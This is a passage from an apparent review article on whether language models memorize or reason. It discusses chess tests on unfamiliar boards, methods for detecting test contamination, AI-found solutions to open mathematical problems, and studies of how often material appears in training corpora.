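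| Model | Illegal: well-known | Illegal: random moves | Illegal: random placement | Loss: well-known | Loss: random moves | Loss: random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 9 | 70 | 287 |
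| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 | 35 | 434 | 830 |

*Percentage of illegal moves and average centipawn loss, from Pleiss and colleagues. Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings. The GPT rows use the moves that the models gave as start and end squares, and the last two rows use standard chess notation.*

Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. Even when the researchers left out illegal moves, the GPT models without extended reasoning did no better on randomly placed pieces than a program that picks legal moves at random.

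The decline in move quality is weak evidence of recall, because the positions also differ in difficulty. Few moves in the opening are disastrous, while one careless move on a random board can lose a queen. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, never made an illegal move, but its average loss still ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 across the three sets. If the highest figure belongs to the random boards, as seems likely, Leela did almost 14 times worse there than on its best set. It had presumably seen few such boards in training either, so the gap could be due to difficulty, unfamiliarity or both.

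### Illegal moves as evidence

Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on the illegal moves. A good move may be harder to find on a strange board, but a knight moves the same way on every board, and checking whether a move is legal takes a fixed procedure and no judgment. A player who has learned the rules should slow down on unfamiliar positions but still make legal moves. Claude appears to follow the rules in 98 percent of well-known positions and 28 percent of random ones, so much of its success on the well-known positions probably came from familiar moves rather than from applying the rules.

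This is a good argument, but Claude's figure exaggerates the effect. The researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers on the random boards reached that limit because Claude started reasoning in free text instead of giving the short reply they had asked for. They counted a cut-off answer without a legal move as illegal. Of the 300 finished answers, 54.3 percent (about 163) were illegal, so roughly 197 of Claude's 360 failures were unfinished answers. The 54.3 percent could itself be too low, because the finished answers may have been on easier boards.

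A more serious problem is that the three sets do not test the same rules equally. A player whose king is under attack, or in check, can legally only move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. The player to move was in check in 54 percent of the random boards, 3.4 percent of the random-move positions and 0.4 percent (2 out of 500) of the well-known positions. A model that knows how the pieces move but tends to overlook checks would score almost perfectly on the well-known positions and very poorly on the random boards, even if familiarity made no difference.

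Checks explain a large part of the result, accounting for 57 to 97 percent of illegal moves on the random boards, depending on the model. In one example, White is in check, but GPT-3.5 tries to promote a pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tries to capture with a knight. Neither move gets White out of check. Among positions without a check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate still rose from 32.7 percent after random moves to 51.7 percent on random boards, so something besides checks made the random boards harder for it.

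GPT-5 with moderate reasoning rarely made an illegal move unless the position included a check. On the random boards, it did so in 21.9 percent of positions with a check (about 59 of 270) and 0.9 percent of those without (about 2 of 230). It made no illegal moves in the 500 random-move positions. Its legal moves on 228 of the 230 random boards without a check are strong evidence of inference, because nobody had ever set up those boards. The failures in check are a real weakness, but it is unclear whether unfamiliarity causes them, because the well-known set contains too few checks for a comparison. A better test would match check positions from popular openings with random boards that have about as many legal moves.

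The model may also misread the board. Like the nonsense words in the cipher tests, an unusual FEN line may split into less familiar tokens. The researchers found the same overall pattern when they changed the notation of the models' answers, but they did not try presenting the position another way. Their argument that a robust reasoner should cope with unfamiliar text is fair as a standard of reliability, but putting a bishop on the wrong square and then moving it correctly is a different problem from not knowing how bishops move.

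There is no human baseline for these boards. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts and novices looked for checks with the pieces shown as either the usual chess symbols or unfamiliar letters. The letters slowed people down, but errors stayed below 1 percent. That task was much simpler than reading a full board from a line of text and choosing a legal move.

### What reasoning adds

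Most of these runs used as little reasoning as the model allowed, so the comparison of minimal and moderate effort in GPT-5 is the most informative part of the study for current models. Pleiss and colleagues conclude from this comparison that chains of thought act "primarily as amplifiers of memorization". Their evidence is that the percentage reduction in loss was smallest on the random boards. Other measures from the same runs suggest the opposite.

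| Effect of moving from minimal to moderate reasoning | Well-known | Random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in average loss, percent | 83 | 84 | 66 |
| Reduction in average loss, centipawns | 46 | 371 | 551 |
| Reduction in average loss on legal moves only, percent | 65 | 76 | 65 |
| Increase in legal moves, percentage points | 3.0 | 21.0 | 52.6 |
| Tokens per position at moderate effort | 3,426 | 11,800 | 16,953 |
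| Reduction in loss per 1,000 tokens, centipawns | 13 | 31 | 33 |

*Calculated from results and token counts that Pleiss and colleagues report for GPT-5.*

The absolute gain was 12 times as large on the random boards as on the well-known positions, partly because there was more room to improve. A model that loses only 56 centipawns per move cannot improve by 551. Pleiss and colleagues prefer relative gains for this reason, but when the starting loss is small, even a small absolute gain can be a large relative one. Reasoning widened the gap between random and well-known positions when measured as a ratio of losses, from 15 to 31, but narrowed it when measured as a difference, from 783 to 278 centipawns.

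The relative disadvantage also comes mostly from illegal moves, which carry a fixed penalty of 1,000. Among legal moves, reasoning cut the loss by about 65 percent on both the well-known positions and the random boards. This comparison is imperfect too, because GPT-5 moved legally on 175 random boards with minimal reasoning and 438 with moderate reasoning, so the two averages cover different boards.

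The figures per token are the least convincing. Pleiss and colleagues divide the percentage reduction by the number of tokens and find an improvement of 22.5 percent per 1,000 tokens on well-known positions but only 3.8 percent on random boards. Even if GPT-5 had played perfectly everywhere with the number of tokens it actually used, these figures would be 29 and 6 percent, because it used more tokens on the random boards. A careful human would probably think longer about unfamiliar positions too, and o1-preview also used more tokens on some rare tasks.

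The increase in legal moves is the hardest result to reconcile with the amplifier account. GPT-5's share of legal moves rose from 35.0 to 87.6 percent with reasoning, on boards for which it could not have stored an answer. Reasoning may well help a model retrieve the rules or a tactical idea, but it must also have helped GPT-5 apply them to these boards. GPT-5 was still much less reliable on them than in the opening.

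A similar problem affects the claim that progress on unfamiliar positions is slowing. The average loss on random boards was 849 for GPT-4o and 838 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but 287 for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. Leaving reasoning out of the comparison therefore excludes most of the progress between the two models.

### A small model that solves puzzles

Researchers often test language models on chess puzzles, whose answers are easy to check. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a deliberately narrow model, KinGPT, to examine how much a high puzzle score means. KinGPT has 25 million parameters, reads positions one character at a time and learned only from positions paired with their best moves. Tang compared three versions of it with ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on games, puzzles and writing about chess. The test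 used 600 positions from 300 puzzles that end in checkmate within one to three moves.

| Model | Training material | Best move found | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, puzzles | 13.3 million puzzle positions | 81.7 | 98.5 |
| KinGPT, engine games | 54,681 positions from games between chess programs | 2.2 | 28.3 |
| KinGPT, both | Both sets | 84.6 | 99.5 |
| ChessGPT-Base | Games, puzzles and chess websites | 27.9 | 83.7 |

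*Percentage of positions, from Tang. The accuracy figures are midpoints of 99 percent intervals.*

The combined version also found the right first move in 70.3 percent of puzzles across 20 themes, compared with 53.6 percent for C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to explain its moves. The two models were tested on different samples of puzzles because the C1 sample was not public, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

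Tang attributes the high scores of chess-trained language models largely to pattern matching. Tang kept the test positions out of KinGPT's training data, so KinGPT must have learned something that carries over to new puzzles rather than recalling the answers. Some of what it learned could be a shortcut, since a puzzle always has a winning move and the answer to a mate-in-one puzzle always gives check. A model can therefore score high on puzzles without written reasoning or much knowledge of chess outside puzzles, and a larger model that gets the same score has not demonstrated either.

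The failure of the version trained on engine games is harder to interpret. That version had about 1/240 as many positions as the puzzle version and saw each one thousands of times over its 25 billion characters of training, so it may have memorized them instead of learning general patterns. To find out whether the type of position mattered, the two versions would need equal amounts of data. It would also be useful to test whether the puzzle version still makes legal moves 98.5 percent of the time on random boards.

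*ChessArena* (2025) describes another narrow success, its own 8-billion-parameter model, which did well when the prompt listed the legal moves and poorly when it did not. Its developers took this gap as a sign of possible memorization, but it more directly shows that the model had not learned the rules well enough to use them without the list.

### Newer reasoning models

KinGPT outperforms other chess-trained models but not the leading general models. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), which introduced C1-4B, GPT-5 averaged 87 percent on 14 of the puzzle themes, with scores ranging from 68 to 100 percent. The combined KinGPT averaged about 70 percent on the same themes. However, GPT-5's training data may include public puzzles.

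Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids this with 100 new positions. A program played the first six moves on each side at random, let Stockfish continue at varying strength, and picked positions where the player had missed the only good move. The best model scored under 40 percent in December 2025. The gap between this score and GPT-5's puzzle scores is probably due to the new puzzles being harder, rather than to recall. Epoch AI removed positions with an obvious capture, and the best two of five human players, each given 20 puzzles, got 75 percent.

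Full games test whether models follow the rules in new positions that arise naturally. *LLM Chess* (2025) found a clear separation between reasoning and non-reasoning models in such games. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each pair of leading models played 40 games without a list of legal moves. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game for illegal or badly written moves, whereas DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10 to 20 percent of the retries came in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think memorized openings partly explain this, though positions also become more complicated as a game goes on. A common mistake was failing to respond to a check, so this weakness isn't limited to random boards.

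The ranking of the models hardly changed when games started from 20 different openings. It therefore doesn't depend on one opening, but all 20 were popular, so the result provides little evidence about unfamiliar positions.

A rarer task under the usual rules is to work out which moves led to a given position. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tested this with GPT-6 Astra, which failed 22 of 24 attempts without tools and 18 of 24 when it could run code. One puzzle required reaching the position in exactly 45 single moves (counting each side's moves separately). The model found a sequence of 47 and ruled out 45 because a pawn would block a bishop. In the solution, the bishop passes through the square where the pawn would block it before the pawn gets there.

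Pricope suggests that the training data may contain few worked explanations of this kind of puzzle, but did not measure this. The 12 puzzles are difficult compositions by specialists, and Pricope chose most of them partly because the model failed on them, so the failure rate is not representative. To test the explanation, Pricope proposes training one copy of a model on the final answers and another on the full reasoning for the same puzzles, then trying both on new ones. If the full reasoning helped more, that would show that it is useful training material, but not that the original training data lacked it.

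## Test questions and research problems the model cannot have seen

A model cannot have memorized the best move on a chessboard that a program has just filled at random. Most reasoning tests lack this guarantee because their questions have been online for years. Researchers can look for signs of contamination in an old test, write new questions, or give models research problems that nobody has solved.

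### Signs of contamination, and how they mislead

Training data can contain a test question, a paraphrase of it, its source document, or a discussion of the test. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that each raises scores through a different mechanism and by a different amount.

If the pretraining corpus is public, researchers can search it for n-grams from the test. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) does this with strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculates

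η = strings that occur at least once in the corpus / all strings from the test item

An item counts as clean if η is below 20 percent and dirty if it is at least 80 percent. For reading tests, the search covers the passage rather than the question, so a question about a Wikipedia article can count as dirty even if nobody published the question. Paraphrased items can wrongly count as clean. A string of 50 characters covers about eight words, so changing about every seventh word can remove all the matches. *Excess Separability* cites experiments in which paraphrased items escaped an n-gram search but still raised scores.

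When the training data are secret, researchers can hide part of a question and ask the model to restore it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied this test to six models and 513 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In one version, the model saw the question, the correct answer and all but one of the wrong options, and had to supply the missing one. A question counted as contaminated if at least half of the tokens matched. But a model can guess some missing options without having seen the question, for example when the other three are "higher prices, higher output", "higher prices, lower output" and "lower prices, higher output".

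A third indicator, Min-k%, averages the log-probabilities of the least probable 20 percent of tokens in a text, on the theory that training on the text raises the probability of even its unusual words (*No Memorization, No Detection*, 2026). Suppose the two least probable tokens in a ten-token question have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04. The score is (−4.6 − 3.2)/2 = −3.9. If training raised those probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3, the score would be −1.4. However, formulaic text or a familiar subject can also produce a high score. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which it was hard to use such signals to tell seen from unseen texts in modern models.

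A newly written test reduces the need for these indicators. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had annotators write GSM1k, 1,205 problems that matched GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new test was probably no harder. Some models of the time scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the leading models did about equally well on both.

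Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K questions tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22b assigned the lowest and highest probabilities of all the models, yet their gaps were similar. The probability a model assigned to the questions was therefore a poor guide to how much it had gained from exposure to them.

### Removing words from the question

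If a model still answers a question correctly after a researcher removes words that a person would need, the model may have recognized the question from its training data. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested whether this conclusion holds.

The experiments mainly used natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The museum closed its east wing in October" contradicts "The whole museum stayed open all year". Without nouns, the pair becomes "The closed its east in" and "The whole stayed open all", which hardly anyone could label with confidence.

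The researchers compared two collections, MNLI and ANLI. MNLI is older and widely copied, and its annotators often used words such as "not" and "never" when they wrote contradictions. ANLI's annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, which left fewer such cues.

To compare models with different starting scores, the researchers calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

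R = 100 × (score on damaged items − chance) / (score on intact items − chance)

OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored 90.8 percent on intact MNLI items and 73.3 percent without nouns. Chance is 33.3 percent with three possible answers, so the model's margin above chance fell from 57.5 points to 40.0, about 70 percent of its original size.

Damaged input also made some models favor one answer. On MNLI items without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer 87 percent of the time, up from 52 percent. Where answer probabilities were available, the researchers corrected for this bias by subtracting each answer's average score before choosing the highest. With this correction, DeepSeek kept 49 percent of its above-chance performance, up from 22 percent.

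| Model | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New items with cues, no nouns | New items without cues, no nouns | New items with cues, only nouns and verbs | New items without cues, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
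| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

*Percentage of above-chance performance that each model kept, from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis. Grok 4.7 is the only model that reasoned before answering, and its MNLI and ANLI figures come from the first 400 items of each task.*

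Every model except Grok kept much more of its performance on MNLI than on ANLI. The contamination indicators did not support memorization as the explanation, although it was an obvious candidate because MNLI is so widely available.

Each indicator was also misleading. Qwen at first restored 56 percent of the hidden words in MNLI and 68 percent in the first round of ANLI, mostly by copying them from the other sentence in the pair. When the researchers hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, these figures fell to 29 and 34 percent. A variant of Min-k% gave OLMo 3 32B its highest scores on the first two rounds of ANLI, where the model lost most of its performance when nouns were removed. An n-gram search showed that the training data of an earlier OLMo version contained more than 70 percent of the premises in those rounds, which come from Wikipedia, but only 1 to 4 percent of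 the long hypotheses. The high scores therefore probably reflect training on the Wikipedia articles rather than on the test.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then checked whether models did better on damaged items whose premise appeared in the OLMo corpus. They made 80 comparisons across four models, four sets of items and five kinds of damage. Only 7 showed a significant difference, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions. Exposure to the source text therefore did not predict robustness. They could not make the same comparison for complete test items, because too few hypotheses appeared in the corpus. The OLMo corpus is also only a rough substitute for the training data of Qwen and Muse Glimmer, which is secret.

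Shortcuts were a better predictor. The researchers trained a simple classifier to guess the answer from the words of the hypothesis alone, and it got 54.3 percent of MNLI right. When the nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 fewer points on the items the classifier guessed correctly than on the others. The advantage reversed when only nouns and verbs remained, because this removed words such as "not". The two OLMo models and Qwen showed this pattern clearly on MNLI, but the hosted models did not. GPT-4o lost 9.2 more points on the items the classifier guessed correctly than on the others.

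### New items with and without cues

To rule out exposure, the researchers created 368 new items. They took premises from Wikipedia pages written after September 1, 2026 and dropped any sentence that shared 13 consecutive tokens with the OLMo corpus. Two language models outside the study wrote most of the hypotheses, some in imitation of MNLI and others under instructions to avoid the known cues. Fourteen volunteers labeled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only items whose labels agreed. The final set has 168 items with cues, 148 without, and 52 pairs from revised Wikipedia articles.

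When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept 50 to 75 percent of their performance on the new MNLI-style items, at least as much as on MNLI itself. This would not be expected if their robustness on MNLI came from memorization. They kept less on the items without cues, though the difference was small for some models. DeepSeek's 4-point difference could easily be chance with so few items, and the eight results are not independent. But the models also lost 11 to 28 points less on the items that the classifier could guess than on the rest, and this difference was significant for seven of the eight models.

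When only nouns and verbs remained, the models did better on the items without cues. This reversal is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it looks, because "not" is a cue but also carries meaning. If we remove it from "The committee did not approve the plan", a careful reader will also give the wrong answer. The results without nouns are stronger evidence, because even a careful reader often cannot work out the answer when the nouns are missing.

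If a model can still answer a damaged version of an item, we can conclude that it memorized the item only if we assume that models without prior exposure would fail. Here, eight models without that exposure succeeded. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on other MNLI examples, also kept 72 percent of its performance on MNLI without nouns. A model could answer damaged items through either memorization or shortcuts, so we cannot tell from success alone which one it used.

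Some of these models may still have memorized MNLI. The classifier guessed 65.5 percent of the new MNLI-style items correctly, compared with 54.3 percent of MNLI items, so the new items had stronger cues. Those cues could have raised the models' scores on the new items enough to hide a small benefit from memorizing MNLI.

A model can also be robust because it knows the subject. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested five of the models on yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical collection. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer. Without any evidence passages, the models kept 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance performance. They probably recalled the medical facts, which they could have done without having seen the test.

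A model that relies on cues in one test may still be able to do the task without them. Every model got at least 93 percent right on intact new items without cues. The models could therefore make the inference, at least on these fairly easy items, though a high MNLI score would not have shown it.

### Problems without a known answer

New test questions still resemble old ones, and the people who write them know the answers. If a research problem really was open, a model that solves it cannot have copied a published solution.

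In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two points can land in the same place. The counterexample, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces, sends (x, y, z) to

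((1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*).

Most open problems need a long proof rather than a single example. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

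OpenAI's algorithm, which Lance Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), has a running time of

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where m is the number of conditions. The first factor grows too slowly to matter here. In the second, log log n / √log n approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any positive c.

OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The computer checks only the theorem as written, so a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) and found the statement correct, for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and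 conditions. It therefore has no practical use, but this doesn't make it weaker evidence of inference.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. This result also has a Lean proof.

In some cases, the literature supported the wrong answer. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes a draft from about two years earlier, which says it is widely believed that no algorithm can solve 3SUM in substantially fewer than n² steps. AI has since refuted that conjecture. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) discusses an AI-found method for multiplying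 large numbers that beats a bound most experts considered optimal. Harvey finds the new bound plausible and remarks that most of OpenAI's other surprising results "were at least supposed to be true". These problems resemble counterfactual tasks because a model that repeated the most common statement about them would be wrong.

### What a solved problem leaves open

These results rule out recall of the answer as an explanation, but they do not show that every part of a solution was new. A model may recall many of the methods in a proof and infer how to combine them, as the mixed adder does with single-digit sums.

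Some evidence suggests that the ideas needed for the proof were already available. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT cites 92 earlier works, and OpenAI's model reached a similar result at about the same time. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) described another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The 3SUM result offers a more direct test. Specialists had tried the same approach by 2023 but left it in unpublished notes because it failed on the examples they chose. After the AI result, one of them gave the notes and two older papers to two publicly available models. Both refuted a related conjecture in under half an hour, and a second prompt brought them within a known step of the 3SUM result. Without the notes, each model failed all three times. The experiment was small, and its prompts also pointed to the right examples, which nobody had known in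 advance. Still, it suggests these models could carry out the approach but had trouble finding it.

Mathematicians disagree about what this kind of inference can achieve. Harvey credits OpenAI's model with "brilliant ideas". Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that settling P versus NP will take new techniques that AI won't find on its own. Fortnow also admits not foreseeing, less than five years earlier, that AI would find proofs at all.

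Success on an open problem is a poor guide to reliability when it comes from a large search. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a valid proof, then 10,000 independent attempts have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.9999^10,000), and a proof checker can discard the failures. Real agents share their work, so their attempts are not independent, but the effect is similar. Even a single long run can contain a lot of search. Claude used 14 million tokens on 3-SAT, more than 800 times the number GPT-5 used on an average random chessboard.

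Published solutions also leave out the failures. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, but its AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it received, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). That is an extraordinary result for research mathematics, but we can infer little from it about how often a model will be right about an unusual question when it has one attempt and nobody checks the answer. A very capable model can still be unreliable on a rare task, as GPT-6 Astra's failures on chess puzzles about how a position arose show.

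### Establishing that a solution is new

A problem may also be listed as open because the people who keep the list have missed its solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found existing solutions in the published literature, according to the website Live in the Future. Finding them was useful, but it was not evidence that the model could have solved the problems itself.

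It is harder to rule out that a model has drawn on unpublished work. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had entered into its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

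If text from Buckmaster's prompts had entered the training data, the model could have recalled part of the method, which would be a form of contamination. If OpenAI's employees had instead only heard that an approach was promising and steered the agents toward it, the model would have had nothing to recall, but people would have helped choose where to search. The 3SUM experiment suggests that such a hint can matter a great deal.

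The usual contamination indicators could not settle either question. Outsiders cannot search OpenAI's training data, and a method can reappear in completely different words. A high probability for the steps of the proof might only mean that they use familiar mathematics. For the first question, an independent auditor would need dated records of the training data, and for the second, the instructions that people gave the agents.

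In a post that Scientific American quoted, Buckmaster called the scale of the models' abilities a far bigger story than the complaint.

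## Counting how often the training text contains the material

Some developers publish the corpora they train their models on, so a researcher can count how often a number, fact or phrase appears there and compare the count with the model's answers. OpenAI does not, so McCoy and colleagues had to use C4 as a substitute for GPT-4's training data.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading a trillion tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools build an index first. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some position in the text to its end, and the array lists all positions in the alphabetical order of their suffixes. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", the suffixes beginning with "the" are sorted as "the cat ran", "the cat saw" and "the dog and", each shortened here to three words, so the two occurrences of "the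 cat" are next to each other. To count a phrase, the program only needs to find the first and last matching entries, which it can do by repeatedly halving the list. This takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduces another tool, WIMBD, which counts and searches text in ten corpora and can find documents that contain several phrases at once. In the table, the first two pairings of models and corpora come from that paper's list, and the Dolma pairing comes from Wang and colleagues' study of distributional memorization. The OLMo 2 entry and all the token counts come from infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page.

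| Models | Corpus | Tokens in the infini-gram index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, GPT-J, Pythia | The Pile | 383 billion |
| T5 | C4 | 198 billion |
| OLMo, first generation | Dolma | 2.6 trillion |
| OLMo 2 | OLMo 2 training data | 4.6 trillion |

For some other models, only an approximation of the training data is available. RedPajama, for example, is a public attempt to recreate the data for Meta's first LLaMA models.

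Counts from these tools can be misleading. More than 60 percent of the documents in the Pile are duplicates, partly because its makers deliberately repeated some sources. Infini-gram matches whole tokens, so a search for "a" does not count every letter a. For a search that combines two very common terms, it checks only a random sample of documents and can return zero for a pair such as "birds" and "oil".

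An index can also make predictions. Infini-gram takes the longest ending of a prompt that occurs in the corpus, called the context, and calculates

P(next token) = count(context followed by the token) / count(context)

Liu and colleagues tested the lookup on human-written text after removing overlapping documents from the corpus. It gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47 percent of cases, and in more than 75 percent when the context was at least 15 tokens long. The lookup has no procedure for arithmetic or logic, so a model could predict much of ordinary text correctly without inference.

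*OLMoTrace* uses an extended version of infini-gram to find verbatim matches between a model's output and its full training data within seconds. A match shows that the text was available to the model, but not that the model relied on it. Other researchers have developed memorization scores for individual tokens in a chain of thought.

### Arithmetic with common and less common numbers

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) was an early study of frequency and reasoning. It tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and two smaller GPT-Neo models on sums, products and conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes. In a harder version of the arithmetic, the symbol # replaced the operator, and the model had to work out from examples whether it meant addition or multiplication.

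The researchers counted each number in the Pile, and also counted how often numbers appeared within five words of each other. They then compared accuracy at the two ends of the frequency range:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

| Task | Overall accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
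| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Multiplication written as # | 3.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Addition written as # | 7.8 | 18.1 | 25.3 | 28.3 |

*GPT-J's accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points, with two worked examples in the prompt, from Razeghi and colleagues.*

Since accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, a gap of 89.9 points means GPT-J got at most about 10 percent of the least frequent group right. Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well with 23 and 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points. They said they were "not making a causal claim" and that other factors might explain the correlation.

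The difficulty confound is probably the most important of these factors. The first number was below 100 and the second at most 50. Small or round numbers are both more common and easier to multiply. Finding 3 × 20 takes one single-digit product and a zero, while 87 × 43 takes four single-digit products and several additions. Small answers are also more common, which could help explain why the gap was largest when the count included the answer. A model that had memorized products would show the same pattern, because it would have seen those questions and answers together more often.

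Comparing 23 with 24 mostly avoids the effect of size, but 24 has more factors, which allows shortcuts such as doubling a product of 12. One pair is also not much evidence. A better test would compare many pairs of numbers that are equally hard to multiply but differ in how often they appear in the training text.

Frequency could also improve the procedure a model uses to compute an answer. To multiply by 87, a model has to represent 87 in a form that its procedure can use, and it may learn better representations of numbers it sees more often. Most occurrences of a number are outside multiplication problems, in places such as dates, prices and page numbers. These cannot supply a stored product, but they might help the model learn how large the number is.

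When GPT-J converted decades to years, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers disappeared as the prompt included more examples. With two examples, the model was correct 76.5 percent of the time and the gap was 38.8 points. With eight, it was correct 99.6 percent of the time and the gap was zero. Razeghi and colleagues suggested that the model had found the simple rule of adding a zero. That is plausible, but accuracy so close to 100 percent could also hide a remaining frequency effect.

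When a model gets almost every item in a hard task wrong, the accuracy gap between common and rare items has to be small, so the gap can grow simply because the model starts to succeed on the easier items. Razeghi and colleagues tested addition with "#" in place of the plus sign. As the number of examples in the prompt rose from 2 to 16, accuracy rose from 7.8 to 26.2 percent. The gap between items whose first number and answer often appear together in the pretraining data and items where they rarely do rose from 28.3 to 49.9 points. Razeghi and colleagues saw growing gaps as a further sign of reliance on pretraining patterns, but the low starting accuracy could also explain the growth here.

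These results also provide little evidence about rare numbers, because the researchers chose from the 200 most frequent numbers, and even the rarest of those appeared in the Pile on the order of millions of times.

### Distributional memorization

Wang and colleagues, who proposed distributional memorization in 2024, counted related phrases instead of single numbers. They listed the n-grams in a task's questions and correct answers. A separate model converted each n-gram into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They paired an n-gram from a question with one from its answer if the angle between the two vectors was small enough. In translation, a pair might be a French phrase and its English equivalent.

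For each pair, they then used the Pile to calculate a conditional frequency:

P(y | x) = C(x, y) / C(x)

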